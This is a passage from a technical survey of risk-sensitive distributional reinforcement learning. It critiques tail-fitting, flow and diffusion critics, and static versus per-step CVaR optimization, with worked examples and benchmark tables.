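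| −0.3 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| 0 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| 0.3 | 14.1 | 18.8 | 34.1 |
| 0.5 | 14.9 | 23.9 | 62.6 |

When the generalized Pareto shape parameter increases from 0 to 0.5, the loss at the 1% quantile rises by only 1.7, but the average loss beyond it rises by 8.7. The average loss in the worst 0.1% of outcomes more than triples.

Samples of returns are usually too small to identify the tail's shape. With $k$ excesses, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape $\xi$ has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt k$. A sample of 1,000 returns has about 50 excesses over the 5% threshold, so if the true shape is 0.3, the standard error is 0.18, and both 0 and 0.5 are plausible. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 13,500 returns.

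### What a fitted tail can gain

Raw estimates of extreme quantiles are noisy, and fitting a tail may reduce the noise only slightly when its shape must also be estimated. Suppose losses beyond the threshold follow the generalized Pareto distribution with shape 0.3, and the agent has 1,000 independent returns. By the usual large-sample formulas, averaging the ten worst losses estimates the 1% CVaR with a standard error of about 2.7. Fitting the scale and shape reduces this only to 2.6. If the agent already knows the shape and fits only the scale, the standard error is 1.7.

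So most of the gain comes from knowing something about the tail's shape beforehand. That knowledge could come from a long record of similar losses, or from a network that learns one shape for many states, if their tails are alike. Fitting can also give a smoother training signal, because all 50 excesses affect the estimate instead of only the worst ten.

With 1,000 returns, the raw estimate of the 0.01% quantile can never fall below the lowest return in the sample. The fitted distribution can give a lower estimate, but that estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the tail.

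### Fitting the critic's own quantiles

The extreme-value actor-critic, or EVAC, comes from Somayaji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. It keeps a quantile critic for the best 96% of outcomes and models the worst 4% with a generalized Pareto distribution. Separate networks output the scale and shape for each state and action. Each round of training has three steps:

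1. To build a target, the algorithm draws from the next state's quantiles with probability 0.96. Otherwise it draws an excess from the generalized Pareto distribution and adds it to the threshold.
2. It discounts the result, adds the immediate reward or loss, and trains the quantile critic on it.
3. It draws values from the critic's own worst 4%, subtracts the threshold, and refits the scale and shape by maximum likelihood.

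The fitted tail lets targets go beyond the critic's most extreme output. But the excesses in the last step come from the critic, not from observed returns, so drawing more of them adds no information about the environment.

Somayaji and colleagues argue that their method greatly reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. At the 1% level, their formulas give a variance 33 times smaller than that of ordinary quantile regression. But the comparison assumes a known threshold and the same number of samples for both methods. Only $0.04N$ of $N$ returns in a data set lie beyond the threshold, and correcting for this cuts the factor from 33 to 1.3, without counting any error in the threshold. If the $N$ samples are instead drawn from the fitted distribution, the formula omits the error in the fit.

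In the EVAC experiments, a robot that went too fast or leaned too far had a 5% chance of a penalty on each such step. EVAC agents exceeded the speed or lean limit on 2.9% of steps for HalfCheetah, 3.7% for Hopper and 3.0% for Walker2d. The lowest rates among three algorithms without the fitted tail were 16.6%, 11.1% and 14.8%. EVAC earned about as much total reward as the best of the three on HalfCheetah, but less on Hopper (257 against 374) and much less on Walker2d (173 against 588).

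These agents clearly behaved more cautiously, but that alone doesn't show that their tail estimates were better. The CVaR that Somayaji and colleagues report is calculated from the critic's own quantiles, so it is a prediction rather than a measured outcome. Each step over the limit also carries a 5% chance of a penalty, so an agent that crosses the limit on 100 steps has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding every penalty, although Somayaji and colleagues describe the penalty in their conference slides as an extreme rare event.

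*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) had applied a similar design to hedging, where a trader takes positions that offset possible losses on options. Its critic models the worst 5% of returns with a generalized Pareto distribution and restricts the shape parameter to between 0 and 1. This rules out a light, bounded tail but allows an extremely heavy one. In the example with a threshold of 10, a shape of 0.9 gives a 1% CVaR of 102.

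The loss function in *EX-DRL* adds another distortion. The algorithm draws tail and body samples in the correct ratio of 5 to 95, but the loss averages each group separately and then adds the two averages, which gives the tail the same total weight as the body. For a fixed target distribution, the output labelled 5% is then the 0.5% quantile, and the output labelled 50% is the 5% quantile. Averaging over all the samples at once would avoid this.

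Malekzadeh and colleagues tested the hedging policies in 5,000 simulated scenarios. At a volatility of 50% a year, the policy trained on 99% CVaR (the worst 1% of outcomes) had a 1% quantile of −13.00, compared with −14.58 for the same algorithm without the fitted tail. Its mean was slightly worse, at −5.35 instead of −5.25. The methods differed little at low and medium volatility. They conclude that their critic predicts extreme quantiles more accurately, but a critic that exaggerates the tail could also produce better hedging results.

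### Fitting observed costs

Extreme Value Policy Optimization, or EVO, fits the tail to observed costs. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require an extreme cost quantile to stay below the safety limit $d$:

$$J_C+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\Big(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi}-1\right]\le d ,$$

where $J_C$ is the mean cost, which serves as the threshold. The mean is a low threshold for a theorem about extremes. If costs are exponentially distributed, for example, 37% of them exceed it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be poor when extreme costs lie close to ordinary ones, and suggest stretching the differences with a nonlinear transformation first.

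To get more excesses, EVO reuses costs from earlier policies and multiplies each by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. As with multi-step targets, this corrects the mean but not the tail, because it rescales the costs instead of their probabilities.

Gao and colleagues ran EVO on eight simulated tasks with six random seeds each. After an initial phase on the navigation tasks, its average costs stayed below the limit of 25, while WCSAC exceeded the limit on two tasks. EVO ranked first on seven of the eight tasks on a score that rewards high returns and few violations during training. It worked with as few as ten samples for the fit on one navigation task but needed more than 20 on another.

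With ten excesses, the standard error of the shape is at least 0.3 for any shape from 0 upwards, so an accurate tail estimate probably contributes little to the success of such small samples. The second term in the constraint acts as a safety margin, which lowers the average cost whether or not it matches the true quantile. Tetteh and Fleming got a similar effect in single training runs by lowering the target for the mean cost from 25 to 10 on HalfCheetah and to 5 on Hopper. An ordinary algorithm then kept even its 10% CVaR within 25. A version of EVO with a constant margin also satisfied the constraint, although its returns were lower.

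### Training a policy without a critic

Davar, Godin and Garrido introduced POTPG in 2024, a method with no critic. It simulates complete episodes, fits a generalized Pareto tail to their losses, and adjusts the policy to lower the resulting CVaR. This avoids bootstrapping, but it is impractical for a large neural network because the algorithm changes each policy parameter slightly and recalculates CVaR each time.

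Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, remove this obstacle. They estimate the shape and scale from the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses:

$$\hat\xi=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right),\qquad \hat\sigma=\bar Y(1-\hat\xi).$$

These formulas are differentiable, so one backward pass gives the gradient for all parameters. The hedging network has nearly 10,000 parameters, and POTPG would need a separate evaluation for each. The algorithm restricts the shape parameter to values between 0 and 1/2. It uses a series of goodness-of-fit tests to choose the threshold from 20 levels between the 80th and 99th percentiles, and uses the raw CVaR if it finds no suitable threshold.

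In their main experiment, Pérez Mendoza and Godin hedged an option on a stock with rare upward jumps. They trained one policy on the fitted CVaR for the worst 0.1% of losses and another on the raw estimate. They tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payoffs.

| Hedging loss | Raw CVaR | Fitted CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
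| Ordinary paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the large gain on extreme paths does not imply an equal reduction in risk under ordinary market conditions. In a separate validation test over four runs, the fitted CVaR led to faster and steadier progress at first, but both methods had reached a similar 0.1% CVaR after about 20 rounds of training.

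Scarce data may not explain the difference, either. The smallest training set had 50,000 paths, which leaves 50 losses in the worst 0.1%. The advantage was present with that set and with 400,000 paths, and neither method improved steadily with more data. A smoother gradient seems at least as likely an explanation, because a threshold at the 95th percentile lets 2,500 losses contribute to each update instead of 50.

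### Where the assumptions fail

A goodness-of-fit test is of limited help in choosing the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that follow a different pattern, while a high one leaves so few losses above it that the test rarely rejects even a poor fit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that passing the test does not establish that the tail is generalized Pareto.

No useful threshold exists for the delivery robot's ramp, which produces a loss of 40 with probability 0.02 and a loss of −10 otherwise. With the threshold at −10, the worst 5% of outcomes are 60% ordinary trips, with an excess of 0, and 40% falls, with an excess of 50. The moment formulas then give a shape of 1/6 and a scale of 16.7. The fitted 5% CVaR is 10, which is correct, but the fitted 0.1% CVaR is 120, three times the largest possible loss. Raw quantiles of the same distribution would give 40.

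If rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, returns are bounded too, so the limiting shape parameter cannot be positive. A positive shape may still fit well over a moderate range, but extrapolating it far enough predicts impossible losses. Forcing the shape to be positive is easier to justify in hedging, where the seller of a call option has no fixed limit on losses, than for a robot whose penalty cannot exceed 1 per step.

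The standard errors above also assume independent excesses, but returns from successive steps of one episode are strongly dependent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single accident with a loss of 100 produces a discounted loss above 50 at 69 successive steps. Treating these as 69 independent excesses makes the standard error of the shape estimate far too small, because they all come from one accident.

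When the excesses come from a bootstrapping critic, the critic's errors also carry over to the fit. In the earlier example with a 0.5% risk on each of 100 steps, a 51-quantile critic estimates a return of 0 with certainty, so every excess is 0 and there is no tail to fit. The convergence proof for EVAC does not address this problem, because it shows that the Bellman backup is a contraction for a distribution written as a body plus a tail but omits the error from repeatedly replacing the tail with a fitted one.

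Finally, extrapolation assumes that the worst losses arise in the same way as the milder ones. Suppose the earlier tail, with a threshold of 10, a scale of 2 and a shape of 0, is combined with a separate accident that causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.05%. There is a 61% chance that 1,000 episodes contain no accident. In that case, a good fit gives a 0.1% CVaR of about 20, but the true value is about 61. If the accident happens once, and the other 49 excesses have their expected mean and variance, the moment formulas give a shape of 0.45 and a CVaR estimate of about 54.

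## Flow and diffusion critics

Flow and diffusion critics don't need a grid of returns, fixed quantile levels or a parametric tail whose shape is chosen in advance, and in principle they can represent any return distribution. Their lower tails can still be badly wrong, depending on how training pairs noise with returns and how many steps the critic takes from noise to return.

### From noise to returns

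A flow critic produces a return by starting from a random number, the noise, and moving it in steps. At each time $t$ between 0 and 1, a network gives a velocity $v$ for the current value $z$, and the critic takes a step of size $h$:

$$z_{t+h}=z_t+h\,v(t,z_t\mid s,a).$$

The value at $t=1$ is one sample of the return. An agent can estimate CVaR by drawing many samples and averaging the lowest $\alpha$ fraction of them.

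The training method is called *flow matching*. The algorithm draws a noise value $z_0$, a target return $y$ and a time $t$, and computes the point $z_t=(1-t)z_0+ty$ on the straight line from $z_0$ to $y$. The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, $y-z_0$, with a squared-error loss. Many lines can pass through the same point, so the network learns their average velocity. With a perfect network and infinitely small steps, the samples have exactly the target distribution.

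*FlowCritic* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses standard normal noise and five steps, which are too few for the delivery robot's ramp (a return of −40 with probability 0.02 and 10 otherwise). At $t=0$ the noise carries no information about the return, so the best velocity points at the mean, and the first step moves every noise value a fifth of the way towards 9. Practically all values are then far closer to the lines that end at 10 than to those that end at −40, and the remaining steps take them to 10. Even a perfectly trained network therefore gives a 10% CVaR of 10 instead of 0. Dividing the returns by 50, which puts them on the scale of the noise, reduces the error, but the output at the 0.6% level is still about −25 on the original scale, well above the true −40.

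Zhong and colleagues prove that if the Wasserstein error of every update stays below $\varepsilon$, the final error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They assume this bound on each update, but their training loss does not guarantee it.

FlowCritic also gives a state less weight in policy updates when its predicted returns vary a lot. The weight is $\exp(-c\,\sigma/|\mu|)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled returns and $c$ is a setting. With $c=1$ and accurate samples, a state that leads to the ramp gets a weight of 0.46, and one that leads to the safer corridor gets 0.89. Zhong and colleagues treat the spread as noise in the estimate, but here it comes from a real risk of falling.

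### Sorting before pairing

FlowIQN, the critic that Groom and colleagues propose, changes how training pairs noise with returns. It draws $K$ noise levels $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and $K$ target returns, sorts both lists, and pairs them in order, so the lowest noise level goes with the lowest return. The network also receives $\tau$ as an input, so the agent can query a low quantile directly, as with IQN.

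If the pairing is random, the size of the loss says little about the critic's accuracy. The same noise value meets different returns in different updates, so some loss remains even when the critic's distribution is correct. A known theorem bounds the Wasserstein error by the loss in excess of this remainder, but nobody knows the remainder during training. If each level always meets its own target quantile, the remainder is zero, and Groom and colleagues prove that

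$$W_2^2(\text{critic},\text{target})\le\frac{e^{2L}-1}{2L}\times\text{loss}.$$

The theorem requires the velocity to be $L$-Lipschitz in the current value, meaning that $|v(t,z)-v(t,z')|\le L|z-z'|$ for any two values $z$ and $z'$. This is necessary because training measures the velocity only on the straight lines, and a critic that has drifted off a line follows velocities from points off that line.

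The factor multiplying the loss is 3.2 for $L=1$ and about 2,200 for $L=5$. Since the error in CVaR is at most $W_2/\sqrt\alpha$, a loss of 1 limits the error in CVaR at 10% to 5.7 for $L=1$ and 148 for $L=5$. A variant of FlowIQN that maps noise to return in a single step has a factor of 1 and needs no Lipschitz condition.

The theorem also assumes perfect pairing, but training sorts a finite sample. The network takes the level as input and minimizes a squared error, so an ideal network learns the average of the returns paired with that level. Suppose each update sorts 32 independent returns from the ramp. In 52% of updates, none of these returns is a fall, so the lowest return averages about −14 across all updates. The learned CVaR at 10% is 0.8, close to the true 0, but the learned CVaR at 2% is about −9 instead of −40.

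### The risk test

Groom and colleagues tested FlowIQN in Machine Replacement, a small environment where the agent maximizes CVaR at 10%. The policy with the best CVaR scores −18.50 on that measure, and the policy with the best mean scores −20.08. They also measured *tail error* in the state where the agent makes its decision. Tail error is the average absolute difference between learned and true quantiles at levels up to 10%. They ran each critic with six random seeds.

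| Critic | Tail error | Runs that found the best policy | CVaR of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 1.3 | 6 | −18.50 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 6 | −18.50 |
| FlowIQN | 7.8 to 8.3 | 5 | −18.55 |
| Value Flows | 8.6 | 5 | −18.61 |
| FlowIQN without sorting | 48.1 to 49.4 | 0 | −20.08 |

The ranges cover 2 to 32 steps from noise to return. The tail error is an upper bound on the error in CVaR at 10% for that state, and the two are equal if all the quantile errors have the same sign. FlowIQN's tail was much less accurate than C51's, but accurate enough to rank the actions correctly in most runs.

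Value Flows, an earlier flow critic, does not sort either, yet its tail error was close to FlowIQN's. Random pairing is therefore not always as harmful as it was in the last row. The unsorted version of FlowIQN probably did so badly because its network still received the noise level as an input. With random pairing, the average return at every noise level is the overall mean, so an ideal network would predict the mean everywhere and the agent would learn the risk-neutral policy. The agent did learn that policy in all six runs.

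In a test without bootstrapping, where returns clustered around −3 and 3, the unsorted critic kept some of the spread. Its $W_2$ error with 32 steps was 1.50, while a critic that always predicted the mean would have had an error of about 3.0. With sorting, the error was 0.65, compared with 0.17 for IQN and 0.23 for C51.

### Averaging over successors

The tests above drew fresh target returns for the same state and action, so each sorted list mixed several possible next states. An offline dataset usually records only one next state per transition. All $K$ target returns then come from that one successor, and Groom and colleagues concede that the critic learns the average of the successors' quantile functions:

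$$\hat F^{-1}(\tau)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\,F^{-1}_{s'}(\tau).$$

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the return is always −10 or to one where it is always 10. The two states' quantile functions are −10 and 10 at every level, and their average is 0. The true CVaR at 10% is −10, but the critic gives 0. Increasing $K$ does not help, because all the extra target returns come from the same successor.

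Quantile regression avoids this error because its update depends on how often returns fall below the estimate, not on their average. If the estimate at the 5% level lies between −10 and 10, half of the returns fall below it instead of 5%, so the updates lower it on average until it reaches −10. Each update uses only one successor, but repeated updates move the estimate to the correct quantile of the mixture. C51 avoids the error too, because it averages the successors' probabilities instead of their quantiles.

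Bootstrapping makes the averaging worse. If every target uses one sampled reward and successor, and the network learns the average exactly, the estimate $q_\tau$ at each level satisfies

$$q_\tau(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R+\gamma\,q_\tau(S',A')\big].$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation, and its only solution is the mean return, whatever the quantile level. If each of ten steps gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, the critic would predict 0 at every level, but the true 10% quantile is −4.

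As a remedy, Groom and colleagues suggest sampling several successors for each state and action, which requires a simulator or repeated data. In the example with returns of −10 and 10, sorting one return from each of two sampled successors gives a 10% CVaR of −4.5, and doing the same with four successors gives −8.0.

### Accuracy under a fixed policy

Groom and colleagues also compared critics with simulated returns on a robot manipulation task. They froze one policy and trained every critic to predict its returns, so that differences between policies could not affect the comparison. They chose 1,578 state-action pairs, many just before a change in reward, and simulated 200 episodes from each. The table gives the $W_2$ distance between predicted and simulated returns, averaged over the middle half of the results.

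| Critic | $W_2$ distance |
|---|---|
| C51 | 12.2 |
| CODAC | 16.4 |
| IQN | 16.7 |
| FlowIQN | 18.6 |
| Value Flows | 54.2 |

C51 was the most accurate, even though a fixed grid can truncate extreme losses. FlowIQN improved greatly on Value Flows, but sorting is not the only difference between the two critics. FlowIQN's results varied the most between training runs, from 16.9 to 20.0.

These distances cover the whole distribution, and even a distance of 12.2 allows an error of up to 39 in CVaR at 10%. With 200 episodes per pair, only 20 fall in the worst tenth and two in the worst hundredth.

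The averaging problem may explain part of FlowIQN's error here, even though Groom and colleagues write that it does not arise in their offline benchmarks because the dynamics are deterministic. The frozen policy chooses its actions partly at random, which produces the spread in the simulated returns. FlowIQN draws one next action per transition and uses it for all $K$ target returns, so it averages quantile functions over next actions just as it would over next states.

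### Distilling a flow into quantiles

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics*, combine a flow with quantile regression. A flow critic learns the return distribution, and a second network learns to reproduce its samples in a single step. Training the policy with the second network takes less compute and is more stable. They chose the quantile Huber loss for the second network partly because Wasserstein distances estimated from sorted samples are biased.

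Their pseudocode approximates sorted pairing without sorting. The noise value that generates a return at the next state is also the starting point of that return's line. Paths in a one-dimensional flow cannot cross if the steps are fine enough, so low noise values produce low returns. The network does not take the noise level as input, so in the two-successor example it can still map half the noise values to −10 and half to 10.

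The second network may lose the tail again. The pseudocode draws noise values at random and assigns them quantile levels in the order they were drawn, without sorting the outputs. Over many updates, each noise value is therefore trained at every level. The plain quantile loss averaged over all levels is half the absolute error, which the median minimizes. If the code follows the pseudocode literally, this network would output about 10 for the ramp whatever the noise, and the CVaR at 10% would also be about 10. Sorting the outputs before assigning levels would prevent this. Chen and colleagues train the policy using only the mean of the outputs, so their scores do not show whether the tail is accurate.

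### The diffusion bridge critic

Diffusion models also turn noise into samples step by step, which they learn to do by removing noise from data. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary diffusion critics collapse to a normal distribution, because each backup adds an independent error and the sum of many such errors is roughly normal. This is a better explanation for the shape of the accumulated error than for a collapse. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.7, for example, adding it to the ramp's returns blurs the values −40 and 10 slightly but leaves them far apart.

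Ding and colleagues' diffusion bridge critic learns the quantile function. It starts at the quantile level $\tau$ and follows a path, the bridge, to the return at that level. With ordinary Euler steps, the path misses its endpoint. At five steps, the error is between 4.3% and 6.9% of the distance travelled, depending on the schedule, so a return of −40 would be off by about 2 or 3. They remove this error by using the exact change in position along the path over each step.

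The critic trains mainly with a quantile Huber loss. An additional *anchor loss* pulls the output at level $\tau$ towards the corresponding quantile of the $K$ target returns from one transition. In 98% of updates for the ramp, all those returns are 10, so the anchor loss pulls the outputs at even the lowest levels towards 10, however large $K$ is. Ding and colleagues recommend a weight of only 0.01 for the anchor loss. When they removed the quantile loss and kept only the anchor loss, the average return of the simulated Ant robot fell from 6,501 to 2,517. Their main benchmarks measure average return, not how accurately the critic predicts the lower tail.

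Ding and colleagues analyse the anchor's bias only for $K$ independent samples from the return distribution. The bias then shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt K$, or as fast as $1/K$ if the quantile function is smooth enough. Both results cover only quantile levels between some $\delta>0$ and $1-\delta$, which they call the most relevant in practice. A risk-averse agent also needs the levels below $\delta$, where the bias can be large. With 32 samples from a normal distribution, the sample quantile at the 0.1% level is the lowest sample, which lies on average 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, while the true quantile lies 3.1 below.

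## What happens when a policy chooses by the estimated tail

An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated CVaR tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if every estimate is correct on average. The error then spreads, because the agent's choices determine both the critic's next targets and its training data.

### The selection effect

Suppose $m$ actions have the same true CVaR, $C$, and the critic estimates each one as $C+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and have a standard normal distribution. The largest of the $m$ errors is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^m$. The chosen action therefore looks better than it is by an average of

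$$\sigma c_m,\qquad c_m=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,m\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx ,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are again the standard normal density and distribution function. The factor $c_m$ is 0.56 for two actions, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

When the actions are equally good, the agent's only error is in its estimate of the chosen action's value. When they differ, it can also pick a worse action, which happens 24% of the time with two actions whose true CVaRs are $\sigma$ apart.

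The effect is stronger for tails than for means because $\sigma$ is larger. For normally distributed returns, the standard error of a CVaR estimated from independent samples is about 1.9 times that of the mean at the 10% level and 4.6 times at the 1% level. If ten actions have the same normal return distribution, with a standard deviation of 10, and each is estimated from 1,000 returns, the highest estimated mean is about 0.5 too high on average, and the highest estimated 1% CVaR is about 2.2 too high.

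Rare losses widen this gap. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the corridor's CVaR at 10% is 8, and can also choose among ten ramps, each with a 2% chance of a fall and a record of 100 trips. A ramp's true CVaR is 0, but its estimated CVaR is 10 if no falls were recorded, and each recorded fall lowers the estimate by 5. The robot therefore chooses a ramp only if one has a clean record. As before, the chance of this is 13% with a single ramp, but it rises to 76% with ten. Adding ramps thus makes this risk-averse robot much more likely to choose one. A clean record raises a ramp's estimated mean by only 1, from 9 to 10, but it raises the estimated CVaR by 10.

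Correlated errors weaken the selection effect. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the part they share moves all the estimates together and cannot affect the choice, so the average overestimate falls to $\sigma c_m\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it. Networks probably make similar errors for similar actions, which reduces the overestimate. But the shared error remains in the chosen action's estimate, and it matters when the agent compares that estimate with a fixed safety limit.

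### Errors in the targets and in the data

In the usual training rule, as *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) writes it, the target for a state and action is

$$R+\gamma Z(S',A'),\qquad A'=\arg\max_{a'}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(S',a')\big).$$

The target uses the whole predicted distribution of the chosen action. If the policy chose that action because the critic missed a loss, the target omits that loss too, and the preceding state looks safer than it is. The policy then moves towards that state.

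Suppose transitions are deterministic, every state offers four equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each backup adds $1.03\sigma$ to the discounted bias from the next state, so the bias approaches $1.03\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 10. Using one critic to choose the action and another to supply its distribution would remove this bias if their errors were independent, but two critics trained on the same 100 trips share errors because the same falls are missing from their data.

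The agent's choices also determine which errors it can correct. Suppose the robot has taken a ramp 100 times without a fall and keeps choosing it, although the chance of a fall is 2%. On average, the first fall comes 50 trips later. If it happens on the 150th trip, its return of −40 lowers the estimated CVaR from 10 to 6.7, and the robot switches to the corridor. This corrects the robot's choice, but the estimate is still far above the true value of 0, and it stays there because the robot no longer takes the ramp.

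An overestimate of risk can last much longer. Suppose another ramp has only a 0.1% chance of a fall, which gives a CVaR at 10% of 9.5, better than the corridor's 8. The robot has a 9% chance of falling exactly once in its first 100 trips on this ramp. If it does, the estimate is 5, so the robot avoids the ramp. Raising the estimate back to 8 would take 150 more trips without a fall, which the robot doesn't make. Even if it tried the ramp at random on 1% of its decisions, those trips would take about 15,000 decisions.

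When the critic is a network, updates from other states can change its estimate for an action the agent avoids, but not reliably in the right direction. In the earlier example of two states that the network cannot tell apart, the estimates reflected the danger less and less as the agent avoided the dangerous state. An agent could therefore learn to avoid a risk, come to underestimate it, and then take it again.

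### CVaR at each step and over the whole episode

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step need not maximize the CVaR of the whole episode, even when the return distributions are exact.

In one of their counterexamples, with numbers filled in, the first step ends the episode with a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Otherwise the agent gets nothing at that step and chooses between a certain reward of 0.05 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. At that point the gamble fails 20% of the time, so its CVaR at 10% is 0, and the agent takes the certain 0.05. The CVaR of the whole episode is then 0.05. But an agent that always gambles gets 0 in only 4% of episodes, so its CVaR at 10% is 0.6.

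The per-step rule does not optimize *dynamic* CVaR either. Dynamic CVaR applies the risk measure at every step to the next state's risk-adjusted value, whereas *static* CVaR applies it once to the total return. Suppose the agent must choose at the start between a certain reward of 0.05 and the two-stage gamble. The gamble's dynamic CVaR is 0, so the certain reward is better by that measure. But the CVaR of the gamble's full return distribution is 0.6, so an agent following the per-step rule takes the gamble.

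To optimize static CVaR, an agent has to remember how much reward it has collected. The standard approach, from Bäuerle and Ott (2011), uses the identity

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_b\Big(b-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-Z,0)\big]\Big),$$

where the best threshold $b$ is the return's $\alpha$-quantile. For a fixed threshold, the agent minimizes the average shortfall below it, and after each reward $r$ the threshold becomes $(b-r)/\gamma$. In the example, the 10% quantile for the gambling policy is 1. After a first reward of 0, the threshold is still 1 (without discounting). The gamble's average shortfall is 0.2 and the certain reward's is 0.95, so the agent gambles.

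Many algorithms use the simpler per-step rule, including, according to *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, the method behind CODAC. On Walker2d, the version of CODAC that maximized CVaR ended with a lower CVaR than the version that maximized the mean. The per-step objective may have contributed to this result, along with noisy estimates. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) says that most policy-gradient methods search only among policies that ignore past rewards, which is not sufficient for static CVaR in general.

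### Static spectral risk measures

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extend the approach of Bäuerle and Ott to *spectral risk measures*, which average all the quantiles with weights that never increase with the quantile level. CVaR is one of these, as is any weighted average of CVaR and the mean. Their algorithm, QR-SRM, alternates between two steps:

1. It takes the learned quantiles of the return from the initial state and uses them as thresholds.
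2. It trains a quantile critic and a policy for those thresholds. The critic's inputs include the reward collected so far and the accumulated discount.

Return distributions can also show how the right risk level changes during an episode. Applying Moghimi and Ku's formula to the two-stage gamble gives a risk level of 25% for the second decision, not 10%. At 25%, the second gamble has a CVaR of 0.2, which is higher than 0.05. Moghimi and Ku use such levels only to explain a finished policy, because earlier attempts to optimize policies with this decomposition turned out to be unsound.

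QR-SRM corrects the objective, but it needs accurate quantiles both to set the thresholds and to compare actions. For a fixed policy, the expression inside the maximum in the CVaR identity changes with $b$ at a rate between $1-1/\alpha$ and 1. If a pessimistic quantile estimate sets the threshold too low by $\delta$ and everything else is exact, the resulting policy's CVaR is therefore at most $\delta$ below the best possible. If an optimistic estimate sets it too high by $\delta$, the shortfall can reach $\delta(1/\alpha-1)$, or $9\delta$ at $\alpha=0.1$.

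The algorithm can also get stuck on a poor policy when its quantile estimate for that policy is accurate. Suppose QR-SRM starts from the policy that takes the certain 0.05 in the earlier example. The 10% quantile of the total return is then 0.05. With this threshold, the certain reward has no shortfall and the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.01, so the policy doesn't change and its CVaR stays at 0.05 instead of 0.6. Moghimi and Ku prove that their objective never gets worse between rounds, but not that it reaches the best value. For CVaR one can search over all starting thresholds, but they consider a similar search impractical for other spectral measures. Lim and Malik's algorithm also takes its threshold from a learned quantile, and *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* notes that its behaviour is generally unknown when the policy is not already optimal.

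Moghimi and Ku compared QR-SRM with the per-step rule and with QR-CVaR, an earlier method for static CVaR. The table gives the CVaR at 20% that the policies achieved in a trading simulation and in a windy version of the Lunar Lander game.

| Method | Training objective | Trading | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-SRM | CVaR at 20% | −0.21 | −13.5 |
| QR-CVaR | CVaR at 20% | −0.27 | −19.1 |
| Per-step rule | CVaR at 20% | −0.17 | −18.8 |
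| QR-SRM | Half CVaR at 20%, half mean | −0.68 | −2.9 |
| QR-SRM | Mean | −1.36 | −8.1 |
| QR-DQN | Mean | −1.76 | −24.8 |

In trading, the per-step rule had the best CVaR at 20% even though it optimizes the wrong objective, but its mean return was lower than QR-SRM's (0.40 against 0.56). In Lunar Lander, QR-SRM achieved a better CVaR when it trained on the mean than when it trained on CVaR itself, and the mixed objective did best. This ranking is tentative because the results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 32. Moghimi and Ku suggest that pure CVaR training did poorly partly because it neglects good outcomes.

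### CVaR at decision time or also in training

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, called this neglect "blindness to success" and demonstrated it in a small maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. Averaged over all crossings, the guard takes only 6.4 points, so the short path has the best mean. In the worst 5% of crossings, however, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the longer path has the best CVaR.

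| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, maximizing the mean | 3 | −73 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only at decision time | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training as well | −32 | −32 |
| Policy gradient on CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

If an agent uses CVaR only at decision time, its critic has learned to predict returns for a policy that maximizes the mean, but the agent will choose its later actions by CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as noisy and apparently meaningless. Using CVaR in training as well makes the predictions consistent with the policy, but the agent trained this way still did not find the long path. An agent that avoids the guard but never reaches the target gets a return of −32.

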